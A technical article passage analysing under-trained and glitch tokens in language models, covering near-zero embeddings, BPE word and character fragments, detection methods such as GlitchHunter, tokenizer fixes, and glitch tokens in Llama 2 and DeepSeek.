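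The formula also works for OLMoE, a full-size open model with public training data. Liu and colleagues found 251 tokens whose input embeddings were shorter than a millionth. None of them occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. The model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens, so some of the 251 may have occurred outside the sample. The lengths are better evidence, because 250 of them lie between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, about the length the formula gives for a row that received no update during the whole run.

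A near-zero length is therefore a sign that a token is untrained. A token that is merely rare should not get this short, because a single update undoes a great deal of shrinking. When Liu and colleagues continued training another model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text, some of its near-zero tokens appeared in the input for the first time. With a corrected update rule, the first update moved each of their rows by about 0.00035, which was more than a million times the row's previous length.

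An input embedding with a size of a few trillionths gives the model almost no information about the token. Models rescale vectors inside each layer, but the rescaling includes a small constant that prevents division by zero, so a vector this short stays tiny. The model can use only the surrounding text, and it should be unable to tell any two such tokens apart.

Most of these tokens still have output embeddings of normal length. Of 979 near-zero tokens that Liu and colleagues sampled from many models, 92 percent had an output embedding at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median. The models may still be unable to write them, because an unused output embedding of normal length can point in a direction that gives its token very low scores. When four models generated 16,384 tokens of Mongolian and Telugu text, none of the near-zero tokens appeared.

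In some newer architectures, near-zero input embeddings also disrupt later training. An ordinary Transformer fills the almost empty position with information from earlier tokens in its first attention layer. Mamba and similar models read their memory of earlier text through a gate that depends on the current token, and a near-zero token closes the gate. The position then stays almost empty through several layers, each of which can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, the gradients grew so large that their computed total size overflowed to infinity. The software then divided all the gradients by infinity, which set them to zero. In the Telugu experiment, just 62 near-zero tokens prevented the model from learning anything from the current batch in about 20 percent of steps.

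### The prompts that confirm a suspicious token

A token with an unusual vector is only a candidate. Land and Bartolo first remove incomplete and unreachable tokens because they do not suit automatic prompts. They then rank the remaining tokens and test the most suspicious 2 percent, which is 993 candidates for each of the three models here.

They use three prompts that should make even a base model, one without instruction training, write the candidate token:

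- The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly. It shows the candidate as input and output 19 times, then gives the input once more and leaves the output blank.
- The second describes an assistant that explains phrases. In an example, the assistant repeats a nonsense word in quotation marks and answers that it knows of no meaning for it. The prompt then asks about the candidate in the same way.
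- The third announces a phrase that repeats indefinitely and writes the candidate several times in a row.

The model continues each prompt by three tokens at temperature 0. Land and Bartolo record the candidate token's probability at each position and keep the highest of the nine values. They count the token as confirmed if that value is below 1 percent. The prompts vary in spacing and quotation marks. Otherwise, a model might seem to fail only because the token merged with a neighbouring quotation mark or because the model wrote the same word without its leading space.

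The threshold is strict. A candidate whose highest probabilities under the three prompts are 0.2, 0.4 and 3 percent does not count as confirmed, as 3 percent is above the threshold. Yet the model never wrote that candidate at temperature 0, because another token must have scored higher each time. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that tokens which pass their test can still cause wrong behaviour. The repetition also makes the task easier than an ordinary request, since the model sees the token many times before it has to write it. The counts of 10, 14 and 178 therefore cover only the most severe failures.

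### Checking the search against OLMo's training data

Land and Bartolo's measures correlated with how many times each token appeared in OLMo's first pass through its training data, over ten orders of magnitude.

The ranking's 993 candidates included 175 (92 percent) of the 191 tokens in the whole vocabulary that failed the prompts. About one in six candidates failed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the other tokens.

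The paper gives the number of confirmed tokens among the candidates as 175 in its text but 178 in its main table. The choice of measure probably explains the discrepancy, because in a separate comparison the count is 175 using the length of the input embeddings and between 177 and 179 using four measures based on the output embeddings. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with Pythia.

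OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case for a search by input embedding length because its developers applied weight decay to every row of the embedding table. The output measures do not depend on that choice and did just as well, so weight decay alone does not explain the result. Land and Bartolo report no similar test of the whole vocabulary for GPT-NeoX or Pythia.

### Why embedding lengths are hard to compare between models

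The developers of these models made different choices about weight decay, so the input embedding of an absent token does not look the same in all of them. Land and Bartolo learned the details for the older models from the developers, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes the later change:

| Model | Weight decay on input embeddings | Input embedding of an absent token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, Pythia | only for tokens in the current input | short, but not near zero |
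| OLMo v1 | none | keeps its starting length |
| OLMo v1.7 | every row, every step | near zero |
| OLMo 2 | none | keeps its starting length |

In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay does not affect a token that never appears in the input. The token's vector keeps its starting length, which is short compared with those of trained tokens, so length is still a good way to rank candidates. In OLMo v1, ranking by length did not work, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings. They report results only for v1.7.

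Ai2 removed weight decay from the embeddings in OLMo 2 to make training more stable. Short embeddings cause large gradients in the early layers, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that embedding lengths settled in a healthy range after the change. Marin, an open 8-billion-parameter model that uses Llama 3's tokenizer, also excludes its input embeddings from weight decay. Without weight decay, the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data don't shrink to zero. A search for near-zero rows would therefore find none, which might wrongly suggest that these models have no untrained tokens.

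Even with the same rule, the lengths depend on how the developers train the model. Liu and colleagues calculate that over a million steps, a token absent from the training data would shrink to about 10^−12 with a peak learning rate of 0.0004, but to 10^−35 with a rate three times as high, even though it would be equally untrained in both cases.

In their survey of 291 published models, they looked for tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text and whose input embeddings have a length below one millionth. None of the 101 models with tied input and output embedding tables had any, while 67 of the 190 models with separate tables did. Tied models can still have under-trained tokens, such as the 3,161 confirmed in Gemma 2B, but their shared vectors keep receiving updates from the output side.

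In tied models, the usual relationship between embedding length and token frequency can even be reversed. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the correlation between the two. In their 125-million-parameter models with the most training, it was −0.66 with standard Adam, so rarer tokens tended to have longer embeddings. With Coupled Adam, it was +0.77.

Lengths are therefore useful for ranking tokens within one model that has separate tables, provided that training leaves its unused rows shorter than the rest. A fixed cutoff applied to several models partly reflects differences in their training settings. Comparing models requires either the training counts or the same behavioural test in each, with candidates chosen in a way that suits each model.

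### How much of the gap comes from the training data

The counts of 10, 14 and 178 come from a behavioural test, so different embedding lengths cannot directly cause the gap. They could cause it indirectly if ranking tokens by length worked less well for GPT-NeoX and Pythia, so that Land and Bartolo never tested many of the tokens that would fail. The ranking missed 16 failing tokens in OLMo, and it would have to miss more than 160 in Pythia to bring Pythia level with OLMo. This is unlikely, since length still predicts rare tokens well in Pythia.

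Weight decay may have changed the behaviour itself, and this possibility is harder to rule out. An absent token in OLMo v1.7 has almost no input vector, so the model has little to copy. In Pythia, the same token would have a short vector with its own direction. Rescaling could bring that vector to a normal size, and the model might then repeat a token it had never seen in training. Some of OLMo's extra failures could therefore come from weight decay acting on tokens that are equally rare in both models. Land and Bartolo also expected the choice of weight decay to affect the severity of the problem, but they did not measure the effect.

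A software change also complicates the comparison. OLMo's tokenizer has more than 200 entries for combinations of spaces and line breaks that it no longer produces, because separate entries for runs of spaces take precedence. Many of these tokens still appear in the training counts. Land and Bartolo traced part of the problem to version 0.14 of the tokenizers library, which changed how it splits text. OLMo was apparently trained on text split by an older version, while users now get the new splits. The unreachable entries cannot be among the 178, since Land and Bartolo exclude such tokens from the test. But the change might have affected other tokens made of punctuation and spaces, and punctuation is common among OLMo's confirmed cases.

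Ai2 also used its own version of the tokenizer file. Land and Bartolo list 50,280 entries for OLMo and 50,277 for the other two models, but three extra entries cannot explain a difference of more than 160.

The best evidence for the role of training data comes from OLMo's own counts, which show that most of the tokens that fail were very rare in its training data. These strings must have been frequent in The Pile, or the tokenizer would not have created entries for them. For example, "medscimonit" looks like the short name of the journal *Medical Science Monitor*, which would be common in a collection with many of the journal's articles or links to them, and very rare elsewhere. This kind of mismatch probably explains most of the gap, but comparing the three models cannot show exactly how much.

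A direct test would be to train the same model once on The Pile and once on Dolma, with the same tokenizer, library and weight decay, and then run the same prompts on both versions. In newer experiments, Liu and colleagues controlled which tokens were absent from the training data, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk controlled the optimizer, but both measured the effect on the vectors rather than on the model's ability to repeat a token.

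Training a model on the same data as its tokenizer does not remove every failure. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained this way and still have 10 and 14 confirmed unstable tokens, respectively. Of these, "FFIRMED" fails most consistently, and it also fails in OLMo. It looks like a fragment of "AFFIRMED", so it could be almost unused even in a collection where that word is common.

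## Fragments of words and characters left over by the tokenizer

BPE itself can cause failures like that of "FFIRMED" because it keeps every intermediate token, including some that become nearly useless as soon as it makes the next merge.

### Why GPT-2 has a token for " TheNitrome"

GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username " TheNitromeFan" (token 42090) and the fragment " TheNitrome" (token 42089). The numbers follow the order in which BPE created the tokens, so BPE made the fragment first and added "Fan" in the next merge.

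Some invented counts show what this does to the fragment. Suppose " TheNitrome" occurs 1,000 times in the tokenizer's training text, and "Fan" follows it 990 times:

1. BPE joins the two pieces of " TheNitrome" because, with 1,000 occurrences, they are the most frequent pair left.
2. The pair " TheNitrome" and "Fan" occurs 990 times. If no other pair is more frequent, BPE joins it next.
3. The text now contains " TheNitromeFan" 990 times and " TheNitrome" alone 10 times. Both stay in the vocabulary.

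A model trained on this text would get only 10 examples of the fragment. If other pairs had occurred between 990 and 1,000 times, BPE would have joined those first, and the two entries' numbers would be further apart. Close numbers therefore suggest that the longer token absorbed nearly all of the fragment's occurrences. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a Chinese example from Qwen's tokenizer. The idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing") is entry 115135, and its first three characters, which nobody uses alone, are entry 115134.

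"GoldMagikarp" is token 42202, 1,251 places before " SolidGoldMagikarp". The fragment probably occurred more often on its own. Reddit writes usernames as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", and the longer token cannot match the name there because it begins with a space.

### What remains of " practition" in ordinary text

One investigator searched OpenWebText for glitch tokens from Rumbelow and Watkins's list and prompted GPT-2 to see which contexts it associated with them. The token " practition" appeared only 13 times in the corpus, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer", unusual forms such as "practitioning", or words broken by a hyphen or a space. Everywhere else, the tokenizer used the longer tokens " practitioner" and " practitioners".

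In one of the 13 examples, "practitionerr", a typing error brings back a fragment. The tokenizer splits the word into " practition" and "err", although " practitioner" and "r" would also fit. It applies merge rules in the order BPE learned them, so "err" (entry 8056) forms before " practitioner" (entry 32110) can. The "er" that would complete " practitioner" is then already part of "err".

The investigator then tried other rare tokens that are parts of more frequent ones. "ortunately" also behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, but more frequent fragments such as " volunte" did not. BPE had created "ortunately" (token 4690) before " volunte" (token 7105), so "ortunately" was more common when it entered the vocabulary. Whether a fragment behaves like a glitch token seems to depend on how many occurrences are left after all the merges. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of tokens,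 and the investigator published a count only for " practition".

### Missing beginnings and misread tokens

In 2023, one of the two researchers behind the original list distinguished two kinds of failure in GPT-3. The model could not repeat "headless" tokens, such as "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately", which lack the beginning of a word. It also failed on tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which it treated as something else. At the time, the researchers could measure how anomalous a token was only roughly, by the share of attempts in which a model repeated it correctly.

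That share does not distinguish the two problems. When ChatGPT repeats "bsite" as "website", it has linked the fragment to the right word and has trouble only writing it without the word's beginning. This is unsurprising, since "bsite" hardly ever starts a word in normal text. The answer "distribute" has no such connection to " SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-2's trouble with "ortunately" may well be the milder kind, as with "bsite".

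Fragments can also cause the more serious failure. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" without the leading space, text-davinci-003 output "solid sectarian". It apparently processed "Solid" correctly but treated the fragment "GoldMagikarp" as "sectarian". The model repeated " GoldMagikarp", with a leading space, correctly, but the tokenizer almost certainly splits that form into " Gold" and other ordinary tokens.

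### How many fragments current tokenizers contain

Sun and colleagues looked for fragments in six tokenizers by running each over C4, a large collection of English web text. For every token they counted how often it occurs in the tokenized text (F₁) and how often the longer tokens built from it occur (F₂). The ratio is

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

With the invented counts above, " TheNitrome" has a ratio of 10 / (10 + 990), or 0.01.

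A low ratio is not enough to identify a fragment, because useful tokens such as "re" or "import" also occur mostly inside longer ones. The researchers therefore measured how varied a token's neighbours are. For the neighbours on the right, the entropy is

S(right) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of the token's occurrences that have the token s on their right. The entropy is 0 if the token always has the same right-hand neighbour and rises as the neighbours become more varied. The researchers calculated it for both sides and used the smaller value. " includ" scores low because few endings can follow it, whereas "import" can precede the name of almost any software library.

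The method flagged 4.1 percent of the Latin-script entries in the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, compared with 5.1 percent in Qwen's, 8.1 percent in Llama 3's and 10.4 percent in Gemma 3's. These shares are rough because the cutoffs differ between types of tokenizer, and the paper gives the cutoff on R for Qwen's type as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another.

Most of these fragments seem to do little damage in current models. Sun and colleagues put typing errors into 10,000 questions so that each error produced a fragment, as when "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly". The accuracy score of Qwen3 8B fell by 1.78 points out of 100, and that of Qwen3 32B by 0.98. When the researchers removed the fragments from the tokenizer and left the models unchanged, the losses shrank to 0.82 and 0.29 points. More than half of the damage therefore came from how the tokenizer split the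 misspelled words, and the rest from the errors themselves.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Byte-level BPE can also leave fragments of characters. The Japanese katakana character ミ consists of the bytes E3 83 9F. Another 63 katakana characters begin with E3 83, so this pair of bytes is very frequent in Japanese text. BPE may merge the pair into one token before it builds ミ, and may then merge that token with the characters before it.

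In an example from Jang and colleagues, the string サーミ能 consists of two tokens, and the boundary between them runs through ミ:

| Character | サ | ー | ミ | 能 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | E3 82 B5 | E3 83 BC | E3 83 9F | E8 83 BD |
| Token | first | first | E3 83 in the first, 9F in the second | second |

The first token probably comes from words such as サービス ("service") and サーバー ("server"), whose third character also starts with E3 83. It may appear often in training, but almost always before tokens that complete one of these words.

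Jang and colleagues suspected that this makes incomplete tokens fragile next to unfamiliar tokens. To test this, they sorted the incomplete tokens into those that end partway through a character and those that begin partway through one. They paired tokens whose leftover bytes form a complete character, and kept a pair only if the tokenizer turned the combined string back into the same two tokens. From these they chose strings that mix scripts, which are unlikely to occur in training data, and called them "improbable bigrams".

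The table compares these pairs with whole-character pairs, using the selection and the four prompts described earlier. The last column gives the result for the same strings with a different tokenization:

| Model | Incomplete tokens in vocabulary | Improbable pairs failed | Whole-character pairs failed | Improbable strings failed when recut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,224 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
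| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 1,222 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,320 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1,307 | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 2,956 | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The percentages are out of 100 pairs, except for Mistral-Nemo, which had only 71.

### The same string cut differently

The researchers used the recut strings to check whether strange strings are hard to copy regardless of their tokens. They split サーミ能 into サー, ミ and 能, tokenized each part separately and gave the model the combined sequence. This should make copying harder, because the tokenizer never produces that sequence from the string and the model has to reproduce more tokens. Yet failures fell by 98 percent in Mistral-Nemo, 90 percent in Llama 3.1 and 64 percent in Qwen2.5.

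This control alone cannot rule out under-training, because the recut version contains different tokens, which may have had more training. However, three of the five models repeated all or nearly all of the whole-character tokens, whose embeddings looked about as well trained as those of the fragments. Together, the two results make it unlikely that under-training of the individual tokens is the only cause. A combination of tokens can be very rare in the training data even when each token is common.

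The results for EXAONE are less clear. It still failed on half the recut strings and on a fifth of the whole-character pairs, so it probably has trouble with unusual strings in general.

Command-R did slightly worse on the recut strings. All 100 of its pairs contained Hebrew, and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested whether that combination was responsible by building 38 Hebrew–Korean pairs from Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Llama failed on 32 of them with the normal tokenization and on 20 after recutting, so the languages alone do not explain Command-R's result. The researchers suggested that Command-R's vocabulary, about twice the size of the other models' vocabularies, might have affected how well it learned its tokens, but they did not test this.

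### How one document fills part of a vocabulary

The long "Lorem ipsum" token in StarCoder2 shows how a single document can add a series of fragments. If a document repeats a long string n times, every neighbouring pair inside it occurs at least n times. When n is large enough for BPE to make the first merge, it is also large enough for the next, and BPE can continue until the whole string is a single token.

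Chizhov and colleagues traced the last six levels of merges that produce this token, which is entry 48263 in a vocabulary of 49,152. Many of its parts also look under-trained. The typo ("ipum" for "ipsum") makes those parts even less useful, because other projects that use the placeholder text would spell it correctly.

Land and Bartolo found two more such documents in StarCoder2's published tokenizer data. Tokens such as "BjKPZFq" come from a file of encoded binary data, and "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, comes from a program file with solutions to a Wordle game.

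Among the 2 percent of StarCoder2's tokens with the most suspicious vectors, Chizhov and colleagues classified 44 percent of these tokens as complete or partial names of variables and functions. In Qwen2.5 Coder, which has a vocabulary three times as large and covers more languages, such names made up 0.1 percent of the suspicious tokens, while non-Latin words or characters made up 93 percent.

Rare entries can also reveal what text a developer used to train a tokenizer. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses them to infer whether a particular dataset was part of the training text. Common strings are poor evidence because they become tokens with or without that dataset.

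### Training a tokenizer without the leftovers

The simplest remedy is to drop a fragment as soon as BPE no longer needs it. In their 2024 method, Picky BPE, Chizhov and colleagues compare the count of the pair that BPE has just joined with the count of each part before the merge:

IoS = count of the pair / count of the part

If this value, called intersection over self, reaches a threshold such as 0.9, the algorithm deletes the part. In the invented example, the value for " TheNitrome" is 990/1,000, or 0.99, so the algorithm deletes it. A fragment shared by several words stays until the last frequent merge that uses it. For example, the algorithm deletes "ould" only after BPE has built three common tokens that contain it.

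With a threshold of 0.9 and an English–German vocabulary of 8,192 entries, Picky BPE removed 160 tokens and replaced them with others. The same test text then needed 0.3 to 0.4 percent fewer tokens. Translation quality mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. The main drawbacks are that the tokenizer takes longer to train and that splitting text requires a new procedure, which replays the deletions as well as the merges. Chizhov and colleagues tested only small translation models, so the effect on a large language model is unknown.

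*Scaffold-BPE* (2024) marks rare intermediate tokens during tokenizer training, uses them temporarily when it splits a text, and removes them from the result. It requires no threshold, and in its experiments it improved language modelling and translation over ordinary BPE. Chizhov and colleagues object that the way it breaks up the temporary tokens doesn't follow the order of training and needs more tokens for the same text. *Pruned BPE* (2026) instead removes tokens after training and gives their places in the vocabulary to other tokens.

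Tokens from a single document need a different rule, because they can be very frequent in the tokenizer's training text. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. Source-Attributed BPE, the 2026 method from Chizhov and colleagues, counts the code repositories that contain each pair. It can either skip pairs found in too few repositories or multiply each pair's frequency by the logarithm of its repository count. A token can't occur in more repositories than its parts do, so skipping a pair also rules out every longer token BPE would have built from it.

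These are the results for Java tokenizers with 32,508 merges each, tested on newer code:

| Rule | Tokens used in the test | Bytes per token | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 19,585 | 3.90 | 32,508 |
| Skip pairs in fewer than 20 repositories | 20,741 | 3.92 | 51,093 |
| Frequency × log(repositories) | 20,552 | 3.91 | 32,508 |

Neither rule makes the tokenized text longer, and the finished tokenizer works with ordinary BPE software. The improvement is modest, though, since more than a third of the tokens did not occur in the test code even with the stricter rule. Chizhov and colleagues report substantially fewer under-trained tokens in small language models with 100 million parameters.

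To address incomplete tokens, Land and Arnett (2025) propose in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* that BPE complete each character before merging it with anything else. Without this rule, an early merge across a character boundary can lead to thousands more. In one Thai tokenizer, 42,831 of the 64,000 entries mixed complete and partial characters. In tokenizers for 12 languages using GPT-4o's text-splitting pattern, the rule reduced the average number of mixed tokens from 5,193 to 183 and the number of tokens per character from 0.282 to 0.280. Training a multilingual tokenizer on 16 processors took 1.3 hours with the rule and 1.2 hours without it.

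Land and Arnett also replaced bytes with a two-part code for each character, which left no mixed tokens. They measured only tokenizers and had not yet trained a language model with either change. The rule should prevent pairs like the two halves of サーミ能, since no token could contain both a complete character and part of another.

Developers cannot remove every incomplete token from a byte-level tokenizer, because it needs some of them to spell rare characters. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that if such a tokenizer has fewer entries than Unicode has characters, either it cannot represent some text or the model can produce invalid byte sequences.

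### Finding fragments before testing a model

Incomplete tokens are easy to find without running the model, because their bytes include only part of a character. The tokenizer also determines which pairs of these tokens a user's text can produce. Llama 3.1's 1,224 incomplete tokens allow about 71,000 such pairs, and Command-R's 2,956 allow almost 1.5 million. Finding the pairs that a model fails to repeat requires testing the model.

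Word fragments are harder to identify. Land and Bartolo picked their Claude 2 candidates by looking for long tokens inside longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC" and "BFrontend" in "DVBFrontend". But searching for tokens contained in other tokens also returns common words such as "perform", which is part of "performance".

Searching for close token numbers helps narrow the list, but it misses fragments that several longer tokens absorb. For example, " practition" is entry 17629, while " practitioners" and " practitioner" are entries 24068 and 32110. After the first merge, the fragment still had many occurrences left for the second. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 also store only the finished tokens, not the pairs that BPE joined. If "abcd" is a token, the tokenizer may build it from "ab" and "cd" in one text and from "a" and "bcd" in another, so there is no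 single record of what absorbed a fragment.

Counting tokens in a large sample of text, as Sun and colleagues did, solves much of this problem if the sample resembles the model's training data. But the counts only identify fragments worth testing, most of which will probably pass. At 4 percent, about the lowest share in their survey, Pythia's vocabulary would contain around 2,000 fragments, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 severe failures of any kind among the 993 tokens they tested.

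## Llama 2, Vicuna and DeepSeek: one vocabulary, different sizes and later training

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 share a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and were trained on the same text, so the same tokens are rare for both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that the chat versions have 1,070 glitch tokens in common, roughly half of each model's total. This suggests that rarity alone does not determine which tokens fail, because it should make both models fail on nearly the same ones.

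### Three tests for every vocabulary entry

The study covers seven models: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B Instruct, and Vicuna 13B. The research group LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning a Llama model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The study's total of 182,517 tokens is the sum of three vocabularies, with 50,257 entries for text-davinci-003, 100,260 for the two newer OpenAI models and 32,000 for the other four models.

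Li and colleagues describe Mistral as a fine-tuned Llama with Llama's tokenizer, which appears to be a mistake. They count 4,861,603 tokens in the instruction collection Alpaca-52k for each of the three Llama-based models but 4,679,054 for Mistral, so Mistral's tokenizer must split text differently. That leaves three models with Llama's vocabulary.

Each model had to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. The prompts showed three solved examples and supplied the opening words of the answer. A token's glitch score is minus the number of tests the model passes, so it ranges from −3 to 0. A token is a glitch token if it scores −2 or higher, meaning the model failed at least one test. The researchers found 7,895 glitch tokens across the vocabularies.

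This definition groups very different errors together. Llama 2 7B gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6, and GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated " davidjl" as "justice", and each counts as one glitch token. The prompt may have caused some errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and Vicuna spelled "doesn" as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n", perhaps because the instruction contains the word "hyphens". One of the solved examples for the repetition test, as printed, also drops a dollar sign from the string it is supposed to copy.

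### The tokens that fail and the wrong answers

Three of the researchers sorted the glitch tokens into five types by hand. These are their shares, in percent, of each model's glitch tokens:

| Type of token | Example | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | "ByPrimaryKey" | 20.0 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 27.4 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
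| No letters | "}}^" | 5.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| Letters and other characters | "\GeneratedValue" | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| At least one non-ASCII character | "réalis" | 45.6 | 41.5 | 36.7 | 5.8 | 8.4 |

Models with the same vocabulary have similar profiles of unstable tokens, but we can infer little about the cause without knowing each token type's share of the whole vocabulary. Accented words may dominate Llama's list simply because its vocabulary contains many of them.

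The researchers also sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms. A model may make a small spelling mistake, as when Llama 2 13B turned the German "wurden" into "werden", or write something unrelated. It may also repeat part of the question, produce random punctuation, or refuse. In one case GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, which has more to do with its safety training than with the token.

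The mix of symptoms differs even between closely related models. In the repetition test, random characters made up 30 percent of Llama 2 7B's failures, 39 percent of Vicuna's and 50 percent of Llama 2 13B's. Across the study, answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

### GlitchHunter: searching by clusters

Running the three tests on a whole vocabulary took about six hours per model. Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, and used this in a faster detector called GlitchHunter:

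1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours among the embeddings, with stronger links between closer tokens.
2. It divides this network into tightly connected clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks.
3. It tests 5 percent of the tokens in each cluster and keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens.
4. It builds a new network from the clusters it kept and repeats the process until no more tokens drop out.

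On eight open models, GlitchHunter found 63 percent of the glitch tokens on average, and 99 percent of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens. Simple k-means clustering found 24 percent, with a precision of 30 percent. GlitchHunter's precision is surprisingly high for a method that keeps a whole cluster based on a small sample. The times for the individual models give an average search time of 83 minutes instead of 365, but the paper states an average ten minutes lower.

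### How much overlap chance would produce

Li and colleagues report overlaps for three pairs of models as percentages but don't give the formula. It is most likely the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number that fail in at least one of the two models. The Llama 2 pair shares 1,070 tokens and has an overlap of 33.56%, so about 3,188 tokens (1,070 / 0.3356) would fail in at least one model. The two sets would then add up to 3,188 + 1,070 = 4,258 tokens, an average of 2,129 per model.

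Two random sets of sizes a and b, drawn from a vocabulary of N entries, share a × b / N tokens on average. With two sets of 2,129 tokens and 32,000 entries, that is 142. If the sets differ in size but have the same total, the product is smaller, so 142 is the most that chance would produce. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Pair | Shared glitch tokens | Reported similarity | Expected by chance, at most |
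|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 1,070 | 33.56% | 142 |
| Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 41.76% | 82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65.04% | 54 |

The similarity of 34 percent is ten times the 3.4 percent expected for random sets of this size. A token that fails in one Llama 2 model has about a 50 percent chance of failing in the other, compared with about 7 percent for a token picked at random. For the OpenAI pair, the chance is 79 percent.

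The set sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. GlitchHunter found 1,494 glitch tokens in Llama 2 7B, supposedly 65 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 2,298. A random half of the vocabulary contained 898, which implies a total of about 1,795. Such a sample should contain about half of the glitch tokens, but the paper reports 39 percent. The two ways of estimating set size give a Jaccard similarity of 31 and 44 percent for the Llama 2 pair, compared with the published 34 percent, and an overlap 7 to 11 times as large as expected by chance.

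Chance is also too low a baseline, because some of the shared failures must come from strings that are hard for any model. A long variable name, for example, is hard to spell or count however well a model has learned its token. Jang and colleagues separated the difficulty of the string from the effect of the token by giving their models the same strings cut into different tokens, but Li and colleagues did not run this control.

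### How much of the difference could be noise

Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and repeated each experiment five times, but they don't report how well the repeated lists agreed. A rough calculation shows how unreliable the test would have to be to explain the difference between the Llama 2 models. Suppose both models really fail on the same tokens, and each test catches a random fraction q of them. The similarity between the two lists would then be

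J = q / (2 − q)

A similarity of 33.56 percent requires q = 0.50, so each test would have to miss half of the glitch tokens. Random variation at temperature 0 is unlikely to cause that many misses. GlitchHunter is unsuitable for measuring transfer because it finds only about 65 percent of the glitch tokens in each Llama 2 model. By the same formula, two independent searches of an identical set would have a similarity of only 48 percent.

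Tang and colleagues use a fixed random seed and always take the highest-scoring token, so each token gets the same label every time they test the same model. Different wording could still change the label of a borderline token, and repeating the same test would not detect this. Neither study measures how many tokens this affects in a pair of models.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) identifies related models by comparing fingerprints based on tokens. When a model's weights were stored at lower precision, its fingerprint had a Jaccard similarity of 0.82 to 0.92 with the original. Models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48, and models fine-tuned from the same base scored 0.39. These scores do not carry over to glitch tokens, but they make it plausible that a separate training run or a round of fine-tuning changes a model's token behaviour far more than small numerical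 disturbances do.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same base model, so they share a vocabulary and most of their training. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In January 2025, Henry searched their vocabulary for glitch tokens (*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*).

Henry tested 70,698 of about 128,000 entries and discarded those with unusual characters. Many of these looked like broken text only because the vocabulary file represents bytes with stand-in symbols, and a reader pointed out that most of them decode normally. The search therefore left out the model's Chinese tokens, although the model was trained on a large amount of Chinese text.

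Henry sent every remaining token to V3 twice. One prompt told the model to repeat the string in quotation marks and write nothing else, and the other told it to say the string exactly as written. Henry then went through the failures by hand, removing trivial ones such as added backslashes, changed spaces and refusals to repeat slurs. These are some of the tokens that were left:

| Token | Typical answers |
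|---|---|
| "CHANTABILITY" | "MERCHANTABILITY" |
| "etheless" | "theless", "nonetheless" |
| " Nameeee" | arrows, emoji, "MR" |
| "FullEDMFunc" | "FullMoon", "Full Machine Translation" |
| "everydaycalculation" | "percentcalc", "FractionCal" |
| "kasarangang" | "°C", "temperature" |

The first two are fragments, and DeepSeek usually completes them correctly. Henry could not find the origin of " Nameeee". When asked who "John Nameeee" was, DeepSeek answered about John McCain, John the Baptist or "John MP3". "kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Henry suspects that the link to temperature comes from the Cebuano Wikipedia, which often uses the word to describe climate. If so, the model has learned something about the token's context without learning to write the token.

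The quotation marks hid some cases. For example, "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits it into several pieces when it follows a quotation mark. A reader who tried it found that the model kept identifying it as a "^" symbol. Li and colleagues also put their tokens in quotation marks, so their lists may miss similar cases.

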